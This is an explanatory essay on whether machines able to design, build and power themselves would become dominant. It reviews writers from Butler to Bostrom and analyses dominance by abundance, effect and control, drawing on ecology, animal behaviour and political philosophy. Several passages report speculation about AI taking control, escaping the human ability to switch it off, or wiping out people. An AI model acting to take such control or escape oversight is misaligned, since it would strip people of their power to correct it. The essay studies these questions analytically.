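# Whether thinking machines would become dominant once they no longer depend on people

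## The question and its history

People often call humans the dominant species on Earth, and the usual explanation is that humans think better than other animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, attributed the human position to cleverer brains, since many other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. Chris Anderson gave a similar explanation in *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, his answer to the 2015 question from Edge, a website for essays by scientists and writers. He argued that humans took over the planet because they can model a future and then act to bring it about, although other species are faster, larger and hardier.

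If that explanation is right, something that thinks better than humans might take their place. Anderson thought it very unlikely that *Homo sapiens* would still be "the dominant intelligent force on earth" in a thousand years, but expected people and machines to merge rather than fight.

Better thinking may not be enough to make machines dominant, since a machine can outthink everyone alive and still run on hardware that people built and can unplug. The question here is therefore limited to machines that can also design their own successors, build their own bodies (the chips and robots, and the factories that make both), and control the energy they run on. If machines lack any one of these powers, people keep some hold over them. Machines that couldn't build would have to wait for human factories, those without their own energy would stop when the grid operator cut the supply, and those that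 couldn't design would be stuck with the last plans people gave them. Writers began discussing these powers at different times, over more than a century.

### Butler's letter of 1863

The discussion usually starts from *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who later became a novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, Butler got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in the colony and published a dialogue about it in The Press before the letter appeared.

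Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of living things, beside the animal and the vegetable, that had developed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*. He thought machines survived according to their usefulness to people, much as animals do through natural selection, so watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Butler argued that people were creating their own "successor in the supremacy of the earth" by giving machines more power every day, along with a capacity for self-regulation that would serve machines as intellect had served humans. Eventually, he thought, man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

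Butler thought that life under the machines might be quite comfortable. The machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people to exist, as much as people depend on "the lower animals". They needed people to feed them, mend them, turn their wreckage into new machines and, above all, help them reproduce. If every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped, Butler argued, the loss of human life would be fearful. He wrote that the machines would be as badly off or worse if mankind ceased to exist.

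Butler was inconsistent about how long this dependence would last. He wrote in one passage that the reproduction of machines would remain "always in our hands". A few lines later he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, because people had an interest in bringing this about, and he observed that people were already using machinery to make machinery. If the later passage is right, the dependence can end, and with it the reason to expect machines to treat people kindly. That reason was never very strong, because it rests on the claims that people treat their horses and cattle with great kindness on the whole, and that eating meat has added more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away.

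After conjecturing that machines would treat people kindly, Butler ends the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine, adding that if people find such a war impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to say how much of this was satire. In a second letter, in 1865, Butler treated machines as extensions of the human body rather than as a rival species, and the novel *Erewhon* (1872) returned to the subject at greater length. More recently, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tested the conjecture about kindness with a mathematical model of AI systems under natural selection.

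### Turing and Good

By 1951 electronic computers existed, and Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised Butler's question in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May of that year. Turing reasoned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the prospect with being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which is possible in theory but worries nobody, because people have lived beside these animals for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. Turing thought the danger from machines was nearer and would almost certainly come within a thousand years, if it came at all.

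Another talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", goes further. Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, people should expect them "to take control", as in *Erewhon*. Scholars still disagree about how far Turing was joking. If the forecast is taken seriously, it is incomplete, because Turing did not explain how the machines would take control while people could still switch them off.

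The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

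Good took that proviso seriously. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, yet when Good tried to estimate the machine's value, he was unsure whether it would be positive or negative. His unit was the "keynes", based on an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. A machine that gave humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely might be worth a million keynes, but the human race might instead "become redundant".

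B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people can make human brains more easily by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. His paper gives no calculation to support the factor of two, and its argument is almost entirely about design. Good remarked that a machine might improve itself by acquiring new equipment, but he did not say who would build its successors or supply their power.

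### Moravec's robots

In the essay *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Hans Moravec (1978), then at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, imagined cheap machines working as programmers and engineers, improving their own software and hardware. Robot factories in the asteroids would make parts for more robots and more factories, and solar-powered machines would find and deliver the raw materials. If the machines reproduced faster than they wore out, their number would grow exponentially.

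In Butler's letter machines take over by becoming more refined, and in Good's paper they do it by becoming more intelligent. Moravec argued that even machines no cleverer than people would have the advantage, because they cost less to make and maintain, so the same resources support more of them, and because their makers can fit them to a job and have them work without tiring. He called them "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche", meaning that they would live by the same work and resources as people, and held that they threatened human existence "however benevolent" they might be. Even machines with good intentions would still compete with people for that work and those resources.

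Moravec also argued that people would not stop automating because societies compete, and those that automate grow richer and stronger. If the United States stopped alone, it would be defeated by the Soviet military or overtaken economically by its trading partners. His preferred solution was for people to join the machines by having a robot surgeon replace the brain with a simulation, one small clump of neurons at a time.

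Moravec expected "truly smart machines by 2010", on an analogy between the pace of technology and the pace of evolution, but they had not appeared by then, and no robot factory has been built on an asteroid. The cost argument does not depend on the date, but it is strongest away from Earth. Moravec pointed out that the Apollo programme spent forty billion dollars to put people on the Moon, while the Viking programme landed machines on Mars for one billion. People in space need a great deal of machinery to stay alive, so the ratio of machines to people would keep rising there, though Moravec added that humans would not necessarily become fewer. The spread of machines through places where people cannot live would not in itself displace anyone on Earth.

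### De Garis and Bostrom on the dominant species

The word "dominant" became central to the discussion with *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), in which the AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought one question would probably dominate the global politics of the twenty-first century: "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" De Garis called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. *The Artilect War*, a paper for a 2008 conference, divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects; Terrans, who would kill to prevent it; and Cyborgs, who hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. In it, de Garis predicts a war between Cosmists and Terrans that would kill billions.

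The evidence for all this is thin. De Garis got the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars. He based the artilects' superiority on comparing switching rates, roughly 10¹⁶ switches a second for a human brain and 10⁴⁰ for a hand-held machine that stores one bit on each atom. Fast switching does not by itself amount to intelligence, and de Garis did add the condition that someone must first make the artilect intelligent. He also never defined dominance, though the paper is about "species dominance". At one point humans become "the Number 2 species" because robots are smarter, while elsewhere the danger is that artilects might regard people as pests and wipe them out. These are separate outcomes, since robots could be smarter than people without wiping them out.

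Bostrom put the worry more clearly by comparing humans with gorillas. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and human fate would likewise come to depend on a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses human brains in general intelligence. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, described the comparison more starkly, with one primate dominating the planet and the other close to annihilation. The comparison concerns whose actions settle whose fate, which is more definite than a ranking by intelligence. It is imperfect because people have advantages that gorillas lacked. Bostrom named one of them, that "we get to make the first move". Another is that today's machines cannot keep going without humans, whereas humans can live without gorillas.

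### Machines in December 2026

The AI systems that now prompt the question are built on models. A *model* is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. In *training*, computers repeatedly adjust the weights, using vast numbers of examples and practice tasks, until the outputs improve. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, and a company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once. An *AI agent* is a model that its makers have equipped to work towards a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Models are mostly trained and run in *data centers*, large buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity. *Chip factories*, or "fabs", make the processors in those computers by etching microscopic circuits into silicon.

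AI agents are now very capable, and companies run them in large numbers. Lo and Zhao cite a report by the AI company OpenAI that in September 2026 it had about 10,000 agents working at the same time on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But people still run the mines, the chip factories and the power grids. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI research organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee went through much of this work, from mining the quartz for silicon to mending a machine on the night shift at a chip factory or climbing a pole to replace a cable. Manufacturers produce humanoid robots by the thousand, but even Cotra, who expects much faster progress than Lee does, grants that these are not very useful yet. Lo and Zhao observe that people also still have considerable influence over which AI systems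 are deployed, funded or copied. So if mankind ceased, the machines would soon follow, as in Butler's thought experiment of 1863. That would stop being true at a milestone Cotra (2026) proposed in *Self-sufficient AI*, the point at which a population of AI systems could survive and keep growing without humans.

### Two questions

Butler, Moravec, de Garis and Bostrom had different ideas of machine dominance. Butler thought that people were already becoming slaves to the machines they tended, but in the same letter he called those machines entirely dependent on man for the continuance of their kind. Whether a master who would perish without the slave is dominant depends on what "dominant" means, and studying the machines further would not settle it. Moravec's machines multiply and spread, de Garis's are more intelligent than people, and Bostrom's control humanity's fate. A reader could accept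 Moravec's whole forecast for the asteroids and still deny that machines had become dominant, because people on Earth might continue to run their own affairs.

What would count as dominance is a conceptual question, and cases that don't involve computers can help test an answer. Ants and bacteria, for example, far outnumber people, but few would say that they rule people. Whether machines would become dominant is an empirical question that depends on engineering, economics and what the machines would be disposed to do with their powers. The answer also depends on what "dominance" means, because a machine population might easily meet one standard and fall well short of another. The prediction is also conditional on machines being able to design, build and power themselves, so someone who doubts that they ever will can still ask what would happen if they did.

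## What it means to be dominant

Ecologists, students of human evolution, animal behaviorists and political philosophers mean different things by "dominance". Four examples help distinguish the meanings. The first is a tree species that makes up most of a forest. The second is the sea otter, which is fairly scarce but protects coastal kelp by eating the sea urchins that would otherwise graze it down. The third is the alpha male in a group of chimpanzees, and the fourth is a slave-owner who treats his slaves kindly and mostly leaves them alone.

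### Abundance and effect in ecology

Ecologists usually call a species dominant when it is among the most abundant in its community, the set of species that live together in a place. *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* (Power, Tilman and colleagues, 1996) gives trees, giant kelp, prairie grass and reef-building corals as examples, since these make up most of the living mass where they grow. Such species tend to have a large effect on their neighbors because they typically supply most of the community's energy and the structure in which other organisms shelter. The definition requires only abundance, however, so a species could in principle be dominant and have little effect on others.

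The sea otter is the opposite case. Power and colleagues called it a *keystone species*, one whose effect on its community is large, and disproportionately large for its abundance. Robert Paine, a co-author, had introduced the idea in the 1960s to describe a predator that stops another species from taking over, as a starfish does with mussels on a rocky shore. Others then used the term so loosely that a group of ecologists met in Hawai‘i in December 1994 to agree on a definition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on Keystone Species* (2024).

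Power and colleagues also proposed a way to measure effect, which they called community importance (CI). An ecologist picks some trait of the community, such as the number of species or the amount of plant growth, measures it, removes one species, waits for the indirect effects to show, and measures again:

CI = [(t₁ − t₀) / t₁] × (1 / p)

Here t₁ is the trait with the species present, t₀ is the trait after its removal, and p is the mass of the species divided by the mass of all the others. To take invented figures, suppose that the trees in a forest have a p of 0.8 and that plant growth falls by 80 per cent without them. Their CI is 1, so their effect is in proportion to their mass. If sea otters have a p of 0.001 and plant growth on their coast halves without them, their CI is 500.

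In this example the trees still have the larger total effect, but the otters have the larger effect relative to their mass. A cold virus that made wildebeest sneeze might have a high CI despite its trivial effect, because viruses weigh almost nothing, so Power and colleagues also required a keystone's total effect to be large. They classed the otter as a keystone and trees as dominants, but they called these placements "educated guesses" and thought it too early to set numerical thresholds for a keystone.

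The biologist Edward O. Wilson (1990), in *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems*, separated dominance from success. Success is how long a species and its descendants last, while dominance is abundance that gives them control over living mass and energy. Coelacanths, a group of fishes that has survived for hundreds of millions of years and now consists of two rare species, would be successful without being dominant. In describing his main example, the social insects, Wilson went beyond abundance to their effect on other insects. After discussing their share of insect mass, he added that they hold center stage "in another, still unquantified sense", because they have pushed solitary insects out of the best nest sites. He had some measurements of mass, but he called this second claim an impression.

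*Demystifying dominant species* (Avolio et al., 2019) complains that different authors use "dominant species" to convey different information. Its own definition combines a species' local abundance, how widely it occurs across the landscape, and its impact on the community. This may help an ecologist decide which species in a meadow to study, but it is less helpful in a dispute about what dominance is, because it hides the difference between the tree, which meets all three criteria, and the otter, which meets the one for impact but not the one for abundance.

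Avolio and colleagues also pooled the results of removal experiments and found that losing a species the investigators had labelled dominant can significantly change how an ecosystem works. Abundant species therefore often have large effects on their ecosystems, though investigators may have been more likely to label a species dominant if they already thought it important. A community can also have more than one dominant species. *Defining codominance in plant communities* (Gray, Komatsu and Smith, 2021) describes shared dominance as common among plants, though ecologists seldom define or measure it.

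### A species that is its own main rival

The biologist Richard Alexander used "ecological dominance" in quite a different sense, to describe how the ancestors of humans coped so well with predators, weather and hunger that they became "their own principal hostile force of nature". Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) turned this into a definition in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. A species is ecologically dominant to the extent that natural selection acts on it through interactions among its members and only weakly through outside causes.

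A species can thrive without being dominant. Kudzu, a fast-spreading vine, does very well, but outside forces still do most to shape it. A species can also have few predators without being dominant, as with eagles and lions, whose evolution may still be heavily influenced by hunger and disease. Flinn and colleagues used the concept to explain human intelligence. They argued that once other people were the main problem, each gain in social cleverness made further gains more valuable, and no outside limit stopped this escalation. Crespi and colleagues (2022), in *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, develop the same model and grant that other models are plausible. The definition of dominance would still make sense if this explanation of intelligence turned out to be wrong.

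Under this definition, the sea otter is not dominant, and the tree probably is not either, since pests, drought and competing species all affect it. Chimpanzees partly qualify, because their alliances with and against each other affect who survives and breeds. But the definition applies to species, so it does not identify the alpha male as dominant. It also does not distinguish the master from his slaves, because they all belong to the same ecologically dominant species.

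The definition also concerns what shapes a species, which is separate from what the species does to others. Animals on an island with plenty of food and no predators might become their own main rivals without harming other species. Writers do not always distinguish the two. CARTA's *Ecological Dominance*, an entry in a catalogue of human traits kept by a research center on human origins, cites Flinn and colleagues but defines the term as success in an environment together with "relative control over it". The entry dates human ecological dominance to *Homo erectus*, about 1.8 million years ago, and also mentions the changes modern humans have made to the land, ocean and air. *Homo erectus* made no such changes, so the date and the changes cannot both be evidence for the same kind of dominance.

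### Rank between individuals

In the study of animal behavior, dominance is a relationship between individuals, usually members of the same group. The idea goes back to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who as a boy recorded which hens pecked which and in 1922 published the result as a "pecking order". *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) traces the definition now generally used to a later review by the biologist Carlos Drews. By this definition, one animal dominates another if it consistently wins their repeated contests and the other yields by default instead of escalating.

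Researchers took decades to agree on what dominance means. In the mid-twentieth century many primatologists treated access to food or mates as a sign of dominance, but then found that food, mating and aggression often did not go together. They also disagreed about whether dominance was a trait of an individual. Researchers now generally agree that it describes a relationship between two animals, and that rank only summarizes an animal's place in the whole network of such relationships. Strength helps to decide rank, but so do luck, earlier wins and losses, and what the rest of the group does.

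The alpha chimpanzee is the standard case of dominance in this sense, and he is dominant only over the chimpanzees around him. If keepers moved him to another group, he might rank near the bottom. According to *Comparative Investigations of Social Context-Dependent Dominance in Captive Chimpanzees* (2018), a dominant animal in a despotic society probably has more power, over more of its companions, than one in an egalitarian society. The tree and the otter have no rank over their neighbors, because they do not have repeated contests in which one side learns to give way.

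The kind master is harder to classify under Drews's definition. His slaves would presumably yield if he challenged them, but if he never does, there are no contests to count. The definition suits animals whose quarrels a biologist can watch, but it leaves out power that nobody has yet needed to use.

### Power that nobody uses

Political philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else has arbitrary, or uncontrolled, power to interfere with them. They call this condition *domination*, and their central case is power that goes unused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry describes a master who is free to whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. Defining freedom as only the absence of interference has implications here that republicans find hard to accept.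 These slaves would have a good deal of freedom, more than the slaves of a cruel master, and a slave would become freer as he got better at reading his master's moods.

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the idea, explains it with a doorkeeper. Suppose that every door in front of a person is open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit says the doorkeeper has "standby control", because the person gets through only as long as the doorkeeper allows it. Control is *active* when the controller hinders a choice, or would do so if the person made it. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit gave the example of the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament repealed it in the 1760s but declared in an associated act that it had the right to bring in such taxes whenever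 it wished, so it was still the colonists' master.

Nearly everyone has some power to interfere with somebody, so what counts as domination depends largely on what "uncontrolled" means. Some republicans hold that power is controlled when it is reliably constrained by effective rules known to everyone, while others hold that the people subject to the power must control it themselves. Pettit illustrates this second, democratic view with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and must answer to her for it.

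Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that domination is a separate idea. They suggest that "non-domination" is an obscure term for how secure people are against interference. If a master is so gentle that he will almost certainly never interfere, his slaves are already secure and have little left to complain about. Pettit answers that people can get this security in different ways, and that someone with a very kind master still has a master. The republican remedy is to make him "less of a master", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, rather than a better person. This answer shows that what someone is able to do differs from what they are likely to do. It does not show how much anyone should mind a power that is very unlikely to be used, and critics can reasonably keep raising that objection.

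Another objection is that parents have largely uncontrolled power over small children, yet most people think the relationship is good. This may be a reason to doubt that non-domination is always desirable, but "domination" can still describe a position. Most republicans now leave injustice out of the definition, because otherwise they would have to decide what is just before they could tell who dominates whom.

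### Holding a position and wanting one

People also use "dominant" to describe someone's character, as when they call a colleague domineering. *Assertive, trainable and older dogs are perceived as more dominant* (2020), a study of households with several dogs, contrasts research on animal behavior, which treats dominance as a relation between two animals, with human psychology, which has historically treated it as a personality trait. Schjelderup-Ebbe treated it both ways, ranking his hens by their contests and describing the top hen's face as radiant with "satisfied pecking-lust".

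Something can be dominant without wanting to be, or want to be dominant without succeeding. A tree species can make up most of a forest though it wants nothing. A kind master who inherited his slaves may be embarrassed to own them, but he is still their master until he frees them or the law changes. A young chimpanzee at the bottom of the group may very much want to be alpha and never get there. Desire matters for prediction, because someone who wants a position is more likely to seek it, and someone who enjoys power is more likely to use it. But showing that an animal, a person or a machine has no wish to dominate does not show that it is not dominant. Whether machines would want to dominate is therefore a separate question, which belongs with the forecast of what they would do.

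### Three working senses

The rest of the discussion uses three senses of the word:

- **Dominance by abundance** is being the most numerous, or having the largest total mass, in a place.
- **Dominance by effect** is changing the living conditions of others more than they change one's own.
- **Dominance by control** is being able to decide how resources are used against the will of others, who cannot do the same in return.

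The definition of effect, unlike the ecologists', compares two sides. Every organism changes its surroundings somewhat, so the word would apply to all of them if it didn't require some asymmetry. The definition also concerns total effect, so a virus that makes people sneeze does not qualify merely because its effect is large for its weight. The definition of control follows Pettit in counting a power even when its holder never uses it, and follows the study of rank in treating dominance as always over somebody in particular. The report leaves out Alexander's sense because a species can be its own main rival without having any power over others.

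| | By abundance | By effect | By control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest tree | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sea otter | No | Yes, in the kelp forest | No |
| Alpha chimpanzee | No | Perhaps, within his group | Yes, while the others yield |
| Kind master | No | Disputable | Yes |

The tree and the otter fail the test of control because neither decides anything about its neighbors. A tree cannot withhold its shade, and an otter eats urchins without deciding what happens to the kelp. The master's effect on his slaves is disputable. Keeping people in slavery is arguably an enormous change to their living conditions, but on a narrow view they change his daily life more than he changes theirs, because they grow his food and run his house while he mostly leaves them alone.

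A master who depends on his slaves, as Butler's machines depended on people, can still be dominant by control if the slaves cannot use his dependence against him. Strauss and colleagues describe work on what biologists call *leverage*, power that comes from controlling something others cannot take by force. If the slaves could stop working without being punished, they would have leverage, and the master would have less control than he seemed to.

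A writer can easily start with one of these senses and finish with another. In *Evolutionary Success*, McShea (2023) warns of such "skids" in discussions of whether humans are a success. A writer may measure success by population growth, show that humans have done well on that measure, and then count effective population control as further success, although it would be failure by the original measure. McShea objects only to changing standards partway through. Similarly, a writer could count robots and then conclude that people had lost control, though the count alone would not show it.

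The same machines can also be dominant in one of the three senses and not in another. If Moravec's robot factories in the asteroids came to outweigh everything alive, they would be dominant by abundance in the solar system without controlling anyone on Earth. Suppose instead that a single AI system held the only means of switching the world's electricity on and off, that nobody could take this power back, and that the system supplied electricity exactly as people asked. It would be dominant by control, even though it was only one system and had changed almost nothing about how people lived. In either case, someone who knew all the facts would still have to choose a sense of the word before saying whether machines were dominant.

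## How humans dominate the Earth, and why

Humans fare differently under each of the three senses of dominance.

### Abundance

Humans make up a tiny share of the mass of living things. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes, bacteria about 70 billion, and humans 0.06 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the total.

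Figures like these involve a good deal of extrapolation, because nobody can weigh all the world's bacteria. For many groups, Bar-On and colleagues took measurements from particular places, worked out how the density of life varies with something known everywhere, such as temperature or depth, and used that relationship to estimate the rest of the globe. They usually averaged several independent estimates. They expressed uncertainty as a factor by which the true figure might be higher or lower, which was 1.2 for plants, 10 for bacteria and 1.7 for the total. Human mass is much easier to estimate, since it requires only a head count and an average weight. Even if the total is wrong by the full factor of 1.7, humans make up between 0.006 and 0.02 per cent of it, so they are not dominant by abundance among all living things.

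Humans weigh nearly nine times as much as all wild mammals, and humans and their livestock outweigh all other vertebrates except fish. Bar-On and colleagues also estimated that the total mass of mammals has risen about fourfold since before the extinctions of large animals that began some 50,000 years ago, because people and cattle have more than replaced the wild herds. The fourfold estimate is less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* traces its figure for mammal mass before the extinctions to a 2008 estimate, and says the media and campaign groups have largely ignored how uncertain that figure is.

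### Effect

The best-known argument that humans dominate the Earth through their effects on it is *Human Domination of Earth's Ecosystems* (Vitousek, Mooney and colleagues, 1997), which added up what people had done to the land, air, water and other species. The table compares its figures with newer ones from *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) and *Planetary Health Check 2025*, a yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

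| | Vitousek and colleagues, 1997 | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 39–50% transformed or degraded | 64% in use in 2020 (Matej and colleagues) |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 362 parts per million | 423 parts per million in 2025 (PIK) |
| Nitrogen fixed for farming | About 120 million tonnes a year | About 165 million tonnes a year (PIK) |
| Fresh water | More than half of accessible runoff in use | Human-disturbed river flow on 22.6% of land (PIK) |
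| Extinctions | 100–1,000 times the pre-human rate | 100–1,000 a year per million species (PIK) |

The carbon dioxide figures are directly comparable, and the level before industry was about 280 parts per million. The nitrogen figures are nearly comparable. Most organisms cannot use nitrogen from the air until it is "fixed", or combined with other elements. Before people intervened, bacteria and other natural sources fixed 90 to 130 million tonnes a year on land. The table's 120 million combines 80 million from fertilizer factories and 40 million from crops such as soybeans, so by the 1990s farming alone fixed roughly as much nitrogen as those natural sources had, and it has since fixed well over that amount.

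The other rows need more care. Matej and colleagues counted all the land that people use, including thinly grazed rangeland, so some of the apparent rise comes from a change of definition. PIK's freshwater figure measures how widely people have disturbed rivers, not how much water they use. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* gives a background extinction rate of 0.1 to 1 a year per million species, so the new range is at least as high as the old one. The range is still tenfold wide after almost thirty years, probably because biologists have yet to identify most species and cannot easily count the ones that disappear.

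Another measure is the share of plant growth that people take. Using a model, Matej and colleagues estimate that plants on land would produce 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon a year if people did not use the land. People harvest, or destroy while harvesting, 10.3 billion tonnes. A further 1.4 billion never grows, because fields, pastures and towns are on balance less productive than the vegetation they replaced. Together these make up 19 per cent of the potential growth. On cropland the share is 68 per cent, even though irrigation and fertilizer make the average field more productive than the wild vegetation would have been.

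PIK gives a higher figure of 30 per cent, measured against pre-industrial plant growth. The different baseline cannot explain the whole gap, because the 11.7 billion tonnes that Matej and colleagues found would be 30 per cent of only 39 billion, and most models put potential growth at around 60 billion. The two groups must also be measuring human use differently. On either figure, humans make up 0.01 per cent of living mass but divert about a fifth or more of plant growth on land.

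People have also covered a good deal of the planet with things they have made. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, added up the solid, lifeless objects that people have made and still use. In 1900 these weighed 3 per cent as much as all living things. The two masses became equal, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. If the water in living things is included, the two masses should become equal around 2037. Most of the human-made mass is concrete and gravel, which now rival plants for dominance if dominance is measured by abundance. Their abundance is no reason to fear them, and the finding is better evidence of how much people have changed the Earth's surface.

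Dominance by effect, as defined earlier, also requires a group to change others' living conditions more than they change its own. Humans clearly meet this requirement with elephants, whales and most other large animals. It is doubtful that they meet it with plants and microbes, which made the oxygen people breathe, and one species of bacteria caused the Black Death.

### Control

Vitousek and colleagues wrote that "we control much of Earth, and that our activities affect the rest". People affect a very large part of the Earth without controlling it.

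People have the most complete control over livestock. They decide where cattle live, when they breed and when they die, and cattle have no similar control over people. People could also decide the fate of most large wild animals, as Bostrom assumes in his comparison with gorillas. But about 90 per cent of bacterial mass lies deep underground, mostly in aquifers and below the sea floor. Researchers have barely sampled these places, and nobody decides what happens there. People also can't easily undo their effects on living things nearer the surface. In the decade before 1997, a new foreign species established itself in San Francisco Bay every twelve weeks on average. Vitousek and colleagues noted that trade spreads many such organisms by accident, and that removing them once they have spread is difficult and expensive at best.

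In the oceans, too, people have had a large effect without controlling it. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) measures animal movement by multiplying the mass of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. It reports that the movement of marine animals has fallen by about 60 per cent since 1850, mainly because of fishing and whaling. Fishing fleets did not intend to deplete the sea, and they damaged their own livelihood by doing so. Similarly, people burned coal to heat houses and drive engines, and warmed the planet as a side effect.

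Although the climate and bacteria have no will for people to act against, control also requires being able to decide what happens, and here people often cannot, partly because humanity does not act as one agent. PIK's scientists track nine "planetary boundaries", limits beyond which they think the risk of destabilizing the Earth rises. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), a companion to this year's assessment, reports that people have breached seven of the nine, and Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026) reports that the pressure on all seven is still rising. The ozone layer is an exception. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons widely because they were not toxic, and scientists were surprised to find them destroying ozone. Governments then agreed to ban the chemicals, and the layer is recovering. People can therefore exercise control on this scale, but doing so depends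 on agreement among people who often want different things.

### Intelligence or culture

Bostrom and Anderson both attributed human dominance to better thinking, which has evidence in its favour but does not easily explain the timing. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to talk or build things as children do. But *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and most of the effects in the table are recent. Human-made mass grew from 3 to 100 per cent of living mass in 120 years, and nobody supposes that brains improved much in that time.

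The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argues that people owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, the stock of knowledge that grows as each generation copies the last and adds something. No individual could work out most of it alone. His examples include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived on fish and on cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills gathered nardoo too, but apparently skipped the preparation steps that make it safe, and died despite having plenty to eat. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

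Henrich also cites tests in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. This suggests that people's advantage lies in learning from others, though toddlers are a poor guide to how adults would compare. If Henrich is right, larger and better-connected populations should have better technology, because they have more people to copy. A study of ten Pacific island societies found this pattern in fishing tools, though the sample is small. Henrich adds the case of Tasmania, where people seem to have lost bone tools and stopped catching fish after the rising sea cut them off from the mainland. Other researchers think the Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because they could get more from other food for the same effort.

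The extinctions of large animals also help show when human dominance began. Around half of the large land mammal species disappeared between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and people contributed to this, in many places before they had farms or cities. Small bands could evidently overwhelm mammoths with what they knew and could do together. Coal cannot explain that, but bigger brains, shared knowledge or teamwork each could.

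### Cooperation and energy

Another explanation, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized in *Sapiens*, is that humans can cooperate flexibly with very large numbers of strangers. Chimpanzees cooperate mostly with individuals they know. Ants and termites work together in huge colonies, but mainly with relatives and in fairly fixed ways. Termites weigh about as much as humans in total but have never come close to human dominance, so cooperating in large numbers is not enough.

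Rosenberg and colleagues provide a measure of how much people now rely on strangers. Measured by mass times distance, the world's food is moved about twice as much as the people who eat it, and most of this food travels by ship. Hardly anyone who eats it knows who grew it. But cooperation is weak as a separate explanation for human dominance, because strangers trust each other because of money, laws and customs, which people have to learn. Much of cooperation may therefore be part of cumulative culture.

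The argument that humans dominate because of their use of energy starts with fire. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking gave early humans more energy from the same food, which let them support larger brains. Humans have small teeth and guts for their size, which fits this, but Wrangham thinks the change began with *Homo erectus*, which appeared long before the earliest secure evidence of controlled fire.

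The evidence for fossil fuels is stronger. By the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used, human movement has grown about fortyfold since 1850 and is now about forty times that of all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. There were already more than a billion people in 1850, so population growth accounts for at most an eightfold rise, and the average person must now travel at least five times as far. Walking has fallen from nearly all of this movement in 1850 to about a seventh, and most of the rest now depends on engines. Human transport uses roughly 300 times as much energy as wild land mammals and birds use to move.

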